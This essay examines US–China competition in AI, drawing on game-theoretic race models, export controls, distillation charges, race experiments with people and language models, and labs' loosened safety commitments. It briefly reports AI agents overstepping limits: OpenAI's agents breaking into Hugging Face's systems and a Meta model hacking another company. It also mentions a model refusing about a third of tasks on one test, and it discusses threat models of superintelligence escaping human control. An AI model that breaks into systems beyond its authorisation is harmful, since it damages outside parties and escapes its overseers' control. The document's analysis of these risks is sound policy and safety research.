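The United States still has courts, competitive elections and a free press that could resist such a takeover, at least early on. That is a good reason to prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance, but it might be better if neither country dominated. And if a superintelligence escaped human control, it would make little difference which country had built it.

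### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know it, but argue that these assumptions make a race far more dangerous. If an American project threatens to disarm China permanently, China has a reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or strikes that it hopes to keep limited. A system that could defeat any army would also be catastrophic if it escaped control. The system could gain that advantage only by improving very quickly, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.

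They think China would hold off only if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the project had come, or expected to win. If China didn't understand the stakes, the United States would have no one to race against. Hiding the project would be hard because it would need enormous data centers. And if China expected to win, the race would be too close to leave the United States any margin for safety.

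One analysis describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. In its example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. It can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better whenever p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%.

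The answer depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which is set at 2 only as an illustration. At 9, p would have to be greater than one half. Above 10, each country would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and the two would be in a prisoner's dilemma. The real disagreement is therefore about how good winning would be. Someone who expects war, loss of control or dictatorship to follow will set the value low, while a president who thinks AI takeover is a hoax will set it high. Cooperation is likely only if both governments fear roughly the same dangers.

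Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. He thinks an agreement on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, where the first country to cheat might win everything.

Katzke and Futerman answer that inspections need not be perfect if both sides strongly prefer restraint, and that satellites can see large data centers. They concede that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make cheating harder to detect. They also assume that a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI, but labs now pursue superintelligence with the same data centers and models that serve their customers.

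### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any rival that came close to dominance in AI, first through cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centers. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, no country could safely race to build superintelligence, and the question of who would keep the lead might never arise. They also warn that officials in competing governments might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

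Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in April 2025 that sabotage probably wouldn't work. Rendall and colleagues note that cyberattacks might not stop a project, and that bombing data centers in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. A government that regards superintelligence as science fiction is unlikely to take that risk, though they point out that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

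There is also no obvious moment when ordinary training becomes a bid for dominance, so a state might strike too early or too late. But even an unreliable threat is a reason not to sprint, since a leader that sprinted would be betting that its rival won't attack. And if sabotage worked reliably, the United States could slow down more safely, because it would have another way to stop China.

### How the export controls work

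The United States has responded to this fear mainly with export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo traces them partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the chips it needs, which are easier to count and block than ideas or people.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most powerful AI chips. Since 2023 the department has scored chips mainly by multiplying their speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license. Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

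Nvidia has responded by designing weaker chips for China. After the first rule, it sold the H800, which calculated as fast as the restricted H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek used H800s to train the model on which it built R1. The government restricted the H800 as well in 2023, and Nvidia then introduced the much slower H20.

The Biden administration tightened the rules again in December 2024 by restricting advanced memory chips. Trump has both tightened and loosened them. In April 2025 his administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and a few months later it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, if the government received 25%. The rule issued the following month required case-by-case approval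 and capped shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States. Beijing also held up purchases at first while it tried to build up its own chip industry.

Rendall and colleagues see this repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach counts looser controls among the ways events have departed from Aschenbrenner's expectations. If Bessent is right that nothing else would matter once China pulled ahead, selling it better chips for a share of the revenue is very hard to justify. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

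There are also ways around the controls. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. It also cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The law covers selling a chip but not using it remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

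### The distillation charges

Chinese labs can also make up for a shortage of chips through distillation, which here means training their models on the answers of American ones. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American labs object when competitors distill their models without permission, and Anthropic says Chinese labs have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this.

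On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write. According to the Straits Times, the agencies thought the companies had potentially acted "with Chinese government awareness", a weaker charge than acting on Beijing's orders.

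The number of tokens doesn't show how much the Chinese companies gained. A few billion would be a tiny part of the nearly 15 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, but a small set of good answers can be very valuable late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason or use tools. The law is also unsettled enough that Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that such distillation is illegal.

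Distillation can help a lab that is behind stay close, but it is unlikely to put that lab ahead, because the student model mostly learns what the teacher model can already do. If Chinese labs depend on distillation as heavily as Anthropic claims, they are less likely to overtake the United States on their own. They would also have fewer new abilities to copy if American labs slowed down.

### Did the controls widen the gap?

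American export controls have limited China's supply of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also quotes a Chinese cloud executive who said that access to restricted American chips has a "huge, really huge" effect.

It is much less clear that the controls have widened the gap between American and Chinese models. Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful" but puts the American lead at "at least several months", and says smuggling, foreign data centers and distillation have kept the lead small. That may be true, but it makes the claim that the controls work hard to test, because a large gap would count as evidence for it and a small one could be blamed on Chinese evasion.

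DeepSeek's four-month lag behind OpenAI's first reasoning model and the six-month gap of June 2026 are different measures, so comparing them can't show that the gap has grown. It is also impossible to observe how far Chinese labs would have come with unlimited chips.

The chip controls may have unintentionally helped China. A shortage of chips gives its labs a reason to train more efficiently, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro. Anthropic replies that labs also need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods. The controls may also push China to make its own chips, but Anthropic notes that Beijing was investing heavily in chipmaking years before they began.

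Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors. After DeepSeek released R1, Amodei wrote that the company's progress made export controls "even more existentially important". An opinion article in The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of using the controls to promote regulation that would entrench its position. The article still supports stronger enforcement, but argues that controls might slow China for a while and can't make other countries rely on American technology.

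The controls have probably slowed Chinese labs, since more chips would have let them train larger models and run more experiments. But there is no good public estimate of how many months the controls have added to the American lead.

### Spending the lead on safety

A lead could also give the United States time to be careful. Aschenbrenner wanted the country to be able to "cash in" part of its lead when AI began improving very quickly, for example by delaying six months to make sure its systems were safe. He thought a two-year lead would allow this, but a two-month lead would leave no margin. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, partly because it thinks a close race would push companies to skip safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate.

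How long the United States can delay without falling behind China depends on the size of its actual lead. If it stops improving its models while China continues at the same pace, its lead shrinks by one month for each month of delay. If it works at half speed for six months, its lead shrinks by three months. The table shows how many months of lead would remain after a complete halt. A negative number means China would be ahead.

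| American lead before the delay | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (Aschenbrenner's close race) | −1 | −4 | −10 |
| 4 months (low estimate for cyber tasks) | 1 | −2 | −8 |
| 6 months (June 2026 estimate) | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| 12 months (Anthropic's lower target) | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 24 months (Anthropic's upper target) | 21 | 18 | 12 |

With a six-month lead, the United States could pause development for three months and still be three months ahead. If its lead were actually four months, the same pause would leave it one month ahead. A cautious government would plan around the lower figure and might therefore allow a pause of two or three months. It could not use those months again unless it rebuilt its lead.

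The United States might lose less of its lead than this during a halt if Chinese labs had fewer American advances to learn from. It might lose more if they sped up or stole the models that the Americans were still testing. Whether a halt is worth the risk depends mostly on how bad it would be to fall behind for a short time. If a three-month lead could be decisive, the United States would have to keep at least that much of its lead. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a few months in second place would be a serious disadvantage but would not lead to conquest, and a longer halt might be worth the risk.

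In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "even an extra year or two" for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks coordinated pacing could provide this time without giving up the American lead. A six-month lead is too short to provide it unless China also slows down or tighter controls first lengthen the lead. China hasn't agreed to slow down, and the dialogue that Bessent described in November includes no such commitment from either government (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

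A long lead would not make AI safer if the government refused to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues criticize Aschenbrenner for assuming that Washington would make safety a priority, and note that the Trump administration has pursued "global AI dominance" with little apparent concern for alignment. One company also could not use the country's whole lead by itself, because top models usually hold first place for only weeks. A lab that stopped for three months would probably fall behind another American lab before a Chinese one caught up.

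## Does racing make developers less safe in theory and in experiments?

A lab that slows down to be careful may fall behind one that doesn't, so every lab has some reason to skimp on safety. Formal models predict that racing makes developers less safe when one winner takes most of the value, safety work slows development, and a disaster would hurt everyone. The experiments offer weaker support. People who played an AI race game for money took more risks after their rival did, but no comparison group played without a rival.

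### A leader with a rival close behind

Much of the later theory starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a short report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, for building AI and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

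A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's founders, given their fear of Hassabis, would have been near the top of this scale. So would Bessent, to judge by his warnings about China.

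Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. The follower would then win and succeed with a probability of about s − D. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. So the follower stays behind as long as

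s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most D/e, or complete safety if D is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result without the algebra.

For example, a lead of 0.2 means that the follower has to take 20 percentage points more risk than the leader to catch up. If enmity is 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4. That would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win. With an enmity of 1, the same leader can choose at most 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.2 or less, it can be completely safe and still win.

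This is a formal version of the argument, made by both Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, that a lead gives a developer time for safety. But by the same formula, a country or company that doubles its lead is no safer if the follower's enmity also doubles. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's affects the result in this derivation. How careful an American leader could be without losing the race would depend on how much its closest rival feared an American victory, so threatening to dominate that rival would make the leader's own position more dangerous.

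### More teams and more information

To compare races of different sizes, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means skill matters much more than risk-taking. At µ = 4, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is four times what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1.

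| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams raises the danger in every row. When capabilities are public, this happens because the top two teams tend to be closer together. At µ = 2, the leader's average advantage falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five, so the leader must give up more safety to stay ahead.

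However, adding teams can reduce the risk of disaster when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

More surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If two teams know nothing about either team's capability and µ = 2, cutting safety by 0.1 raises a team's chance of winning by only five percentage points, which isn't enough to justify the added risk of disaster. Once capabilities are public, a team that is slightly behind knows that a small cut would put it ahead, and the leader has to respond.

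The risk usually falls in between when each team knows only its own capability. The strongest team always wins, so a dangerous winner is likely only when every team is weak. When capabilities are public, danger arises whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often. But public capabilities are safer if skill and enmity both matter little. For example, with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when everything is public and 78% when each team knows only its own capability.

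In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to the no-information case, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Labs now publish test results with their models, and outside organizations rank them. This has moved the race towards the more dangerous public-information case, though labs still hide some of their best systems. Armstrong and colleagues warn that more secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to build. They would rather reduce enmity, encourage teams to merge, and favor research methods that offer little reward for taking risks.

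### How much faster do racing labs go?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, holds safety work fixed and asks how fast labs choose to go, whereas Armstrong and colleagues ask how much safety a team gives up. Gan models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its compute into safety research, chooses how much to put into making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

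The danger at any moment depends on how capable the models are, how fast they are improving, and how much the lab has learned about safety. Going slower lets a lab learn more before it reaches each level of capability, but the lab also spends more months at each level. A catastrophe at one lab wipes out what every lab has at stake. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5.

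Gan calls the danger that one more month of delay would remove the value of a month, V. Under a common rule that sets the pace for every lab, the labs should accept the delay if V is at least r, the monthly cost of waiting for their money. A racing lab gets less out of waiting. With N labs, its own research causes 1/N of the danger, so its delay removes only V/N. It also loses ground to its rivals, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how strongly early arrival improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The lab waits only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives

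V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the right side is about 8.3% a month. A rule shared by all the labs requires only 0.25%, so a racing lab would need about 33 times as much added safety to accept a month's delay.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
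| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Same rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The figures in the row for three racing labs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three racing labs would put half their compute into capability research. The model then estimates how much would change if the race ended, and this estimate depends heavily on the starting risk. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69. If the starting probability is below about 12%, no value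 of κ fits, because the labs would put more than half their compute into capability research even without a contest.

The common rule is also extreme. Putting 0.06% of compute into capability research is close to stopping it. The labs would still finish within six years only because Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months, which multiplies it by almost 3,000 over 69 months. The rule maximizes the labs' joint profit and leaves out what customers would gain from better AI and what people outside the labs would lose in a catastrophe, so it isn't an estimate of the best pace for society.

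A delay helps in this model only if researchers use the time to learn how to make AI safer. If they learned nothing, waiting would just expose everyone to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. People may therefore disagree about a pause because they disagree about how much safety researchers could learn during one.

More safety work alone has a limited effect because labs respond by going faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs raise their capability research to 75% of compute, the most they can, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 54%. With the same safety share under a common rule, it would be 4%. A single careful lab also has a limited effect. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75%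 to 57%.

### Adding labs or sharing what they find

A fourth lab makes the others race harder because each lab's own research causes a smaller share of the total danger and because there is one more rival to take customers from. In the main version of the model, the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the extra risk comes entirely from faster racing. Gan also tries a version in which every new lab adds its own danger. Individual labs may then slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises with each added lab, up to the five Gan tested.

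Sharing has the opposite effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, because each lab's research would speed up all the others. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. This is an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Labs would also have to publish their methods as they discover them, but by the time a lab releases a model's weights, it has usually finished the work and had time to profit from its lead.

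Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about rivals can make a race more dangerous, while Gan finds that publishing everything can end the race. Both can be right, because the teams in Armstrong's model learn who is ahead but can't use each other's work, so a close race stays close and tense. In Gan's model they share the work itself, so nobody can be ahead. Secrecy is also a problem for any agreement to slow down. Gan summarizes a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

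### People in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave under this kind of pressure in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose safe development and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

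A winner who had played unsafe could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers kept their earnings from the rounds no matter how often they had played unsafe.

After the first round, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had planned to compare the two riskier groups, and found no difference between them. Players in the 10% group, which was added later, chose unsafe development more often than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict how they played.

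The rules may explain why a maximum setback risk of 90% deterred people so little. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe choice is enough to win, and it brings a 10% chance of a setback even in the riskiest group. A player who makes that one choice can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout and splitting the prize. One unsafe choice therefore has a higher expected return than playing safe at every level of risk, as long as the rival doesn't make one too.

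A rival's unsafe choice in the previous round was the strongest predictor of unsafe choices in Fernández Domingos and Han's main analysis. In the fullest version of that analysis, a rival's unsafe choice raised by about 80% the odds that a player who had just played safe would choose unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, the effect in the title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). Without adjusting for each player's first choice, the p-value was 0.113. For players who had just played unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned, both the copying effect and the falling-behind effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

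These findings are exploratory, and the researchers caution that they aren't causal estimates, because earlier choices influenced both a player's position and what they did next. The finding that players copied a rival's risks is the better supported of the two. It also fits Armstrong and colleagues' concern about information, since players saw every move their rival made.

The experiment can't show how much racing itself reduces safety. Every participant had a rival, and two unsafe players earned twice as much per round as two safe ones, so people had a reason besides winning to choose unsafe development. A much better test would have some people develop the technology alone, with the same payments for speed. The stakes were also tiny, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

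### Language models in the same race

Several lab leaders expect AI to do more of the work of developing AI, so how AI systems handle this trade-off also matters. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves.

The table shows how often five of the models chose unsafe development at each maximum risk. The human figures leave out the first round. The first row is a prediction from evolutionary game theory, which assumes that strategies spread when they earn more than others.

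| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The other two models were more cautious on average. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe 22% of the time, compared with 33% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 reacted most sharply to the risk, choosing unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Neither people nor any of the five models in the table came close to the near-total switch to safety that the theory predicts at 90%.

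Falling behind affected the models differently. In races with three to five players, GPT-5 nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. GPT-5.4 nano chose it about 85% of the time regardless of its position. Adding players had no consistent effect on either model, though each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

Instructions affected the models' choices far more than the race did. Pham and colleagues had some models play a cautious executive and others play one who liked risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An AI system's behavior in a race could therefore depend mostly on its developer's instructions, and a developer under pressure might tell it to hurry.

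It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. The seven models may have done better, but Pham and colleagues didn't give them the same test. Five of the seven were also small, cheap versions rather than their makers' best. The study is a good reason not to assume that AI systems would race the way people do, but it provides little evidence of how the strongest models would act when the consequences are real.

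### Does one winner take everything?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the first team to finish decides the outcome for everyone. Today's market doesn't work that way, since the top model usually loses first place within weeks and several labs have large businesses at once. Gan's model allows for softer competition by varying how much an early arrival counts. If it counted for half as much, three racing labs would put 8% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it counted for twice as much, they would put in 95%, and the chance would be 81%.

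But labs respond to the prize they expect, which may differ from the one the market offers now. A lab that thinks self-improving AI will turn a small lead into a permanent one has reason to act as if the winner takes everything, even if its customers can easily switch to a rival today. Believing that a lead will be decisive could therefore make the race more dangerous even if the belief is false.

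### What if safety also sells?

Safety work often slows developers down. Chips that run safety experiments can't train a stronger model at the same time, and a lab that waits for test results releases its product later. Safeguards can also make a product less useful, as when Fable 5 refused about a third of the tasks on one test.

Other safety work makes a product better. Businesses want a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data, and some researchers prefer to work for a careful lab. To include these benefits in Armstrong and colleagues' model, suppose a team recovers a share b of the speed it gives up for safety, through extra revenue or better staff. Its score is then c − (1 − b)s, and by the same steps as before, the leader can maintain a safety level of D/(e(1 − b)). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, that level is 0.2 if the team recovers none of the lost speed,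 0.4 if it recovers half, and 1, or complete safety, if it recovers 80%.

If b is greater than 1, safety helps a team advance more than it slows the team down, so a team that neglects it falls behind. Competition would then push rivals to match better standards, creating a race to the top. The original model produces a race to the bottom, in which competition lowers standards.

The value of b probably differs a lot from one danger to another. Customers quickly notice when a model invents facts or deletes files. They can't easily tell whether a model would deceive its developers if it became much more capable, and each customer would get only a tiny part of the benefit of preventing that. Competition may therefore improve everyday reliability while doing little to protect against catastrophe, or even weakening that protection. A lab's advertised safety record could be accurate about everyday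 reliability even if the lab does too little to prevent catastrophe.

Labs might also use better safety methods to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. But racing labs speed up in response, so the chance falls only to 66%.

### What if an accident harms only its maker?

Both models assume that a disaster harms every team equally, however careful each one was. This makes caution less rewarding, because a careful team that loses the race is still exposed to the winner's mistakes. If an accident ruined only the team that caused it, a team that was behind would have a reason to hold back and let the leader take the risk.

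Armstrong and colleagues' model can include this too. Let v be what the follower gets if the leader's AI fails. In the original model v is 0, and it would be 1 if the follower could then go on to certain success. Letting the leader win is now worth s(1 − e) + (1 − s)v to the follower, and overtaking is still worth s − D. The follower stays behind as long as

s ≤ (D + v)/(e + v).

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the level of safety the leader can maintain rises from 0.2 to 0.6 as v goes from 0 to 1. Gan gets a similar result by making each lab count all the danger its own research adds, instead of a third of it. The labs still compete for the prize, but they put only 3.1% of their compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%.

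Even so, developers who would bear the losses themselves won't necessarily be cautious. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, only a winner could suffer a setback, and participants still chose unsafe development more than half the time.

Some AI failures mainly hurt the company responsible, such as a faulty product that drives its customers away. Others hurt outsiders, as when one of Meta's models hacked another company, and the developer is penalized only if a court, a regulator or its own customers act. A system that escaped human control or helped someone release a pathogen could harm people everywhere, including those at more careful labs. Legal liability could make a lab take more of these harms into account, but no company can pay more in damages than it is worth. Liability is therefore weakest as a deterrent to the largest disasters, which are also the ones that the shared-disaster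 models fit best.

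## What has competition done to the labs' safety commitments?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each dropped or loosened a safety promise since the start of 2025, and each referred to competition when it did so. Over the same period, many more developers began to publish safety frameworks (policies on the safeguards they require before training or releasing more capable models) and system cards (reports on a model's capabilities, risks and tests). Competition seems to have most weakened the promises that could make a company fall behind its rivals, while less demanding practices have spread.

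A company that blames its rivals for a change to its safety commitments may have had other reasons, such as finding a promise expensive or badly designed. A useful test is whether it would probably have made the same change without rivals.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival close to AGI because it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It left the details to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." Five years later, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this clause as one of the ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

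The promise does not appear in the principles that Altman published in April 2026. In the nearest passage, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI would remain a competitor while it cooperated, whereas under the charter it would stop competing and help another developer finish.

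OpenAI has neither renewed nor withdrawn its charter's promise to step aside, even though Altman wrote in the same principles that the company would be transparent about "when, how, and why" they change. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so Euronews (2026) went a little too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

The promise would be hard to enforce even if OpenAI still stood by it. It applies only when another project is closer to AGI, and Brockman thinks OpenAI is already there. Anthropic would be the obvious candidate, since former OpenAI staff founded it and it has topped one of the main rankings for much of 2026. The two companies came closest to joining in November 2023, when the board that had just fired Altman reportedly approached Amodei about a merger, and he declined. OpenAI has not said why it left the clause out. Rivalry is a plausible reason,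 since its investors would be unlikely to want it to hand its work to a competitor.

Critics also cite OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement, which is weak evidence of a change in policy and even weaker evidence of pressure from rivals. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the company removed the word when it restructured into a for-profit. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that the 2024 version is one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But OpenAI's charter has used nearly the same sentence since 2018, also without "safely".

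### Permission to respond to a careless rival

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. A model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development too. But if another developer releases a system at one of these levels without comparable protection, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

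To invoke the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that a change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

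The clause has some logic. If a rival already offers an unprotected model that helps people make a pathogen, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm, because anyone it turns away can go to the rival. But if every lab adopted the clause, all of them could lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. Labs might also be able to invoke it often. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on cyber tasks suggests that, within months of OpenAI reaching a new level, a developer could publish an open model with similar hacking skills and no reliable safeguards.

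Under a less noticed passage that may matter more, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are good enough for a release. That includes what rivals have released and how they protect it. None of the clause's conditions applies to this judgment, although OpenAI promises to publish its general reasoning for major releases. A rival's carelessness could therefore affect an ordinary decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

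The clause is entirely a product of rivalry, since a company with no rivals would have no use for it. In the same revision, OpenAI also stopped treating political persuasion as one of the framework's main risks, on the grounds that it did not meet the definition of severe harm, but nothing ties that decision to a competitor.

OpenAI's best-known decisions of 2026 have so far been toward more caution. In August it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and applying tougher safeguards during training, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases" and that it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These changes followed a July incident in which OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face,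 a company that hosts AI models. For at least a few months, this serious accident seems to have increased OpenAI's caution more than competition had reduced it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the framework a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had measures that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

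Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

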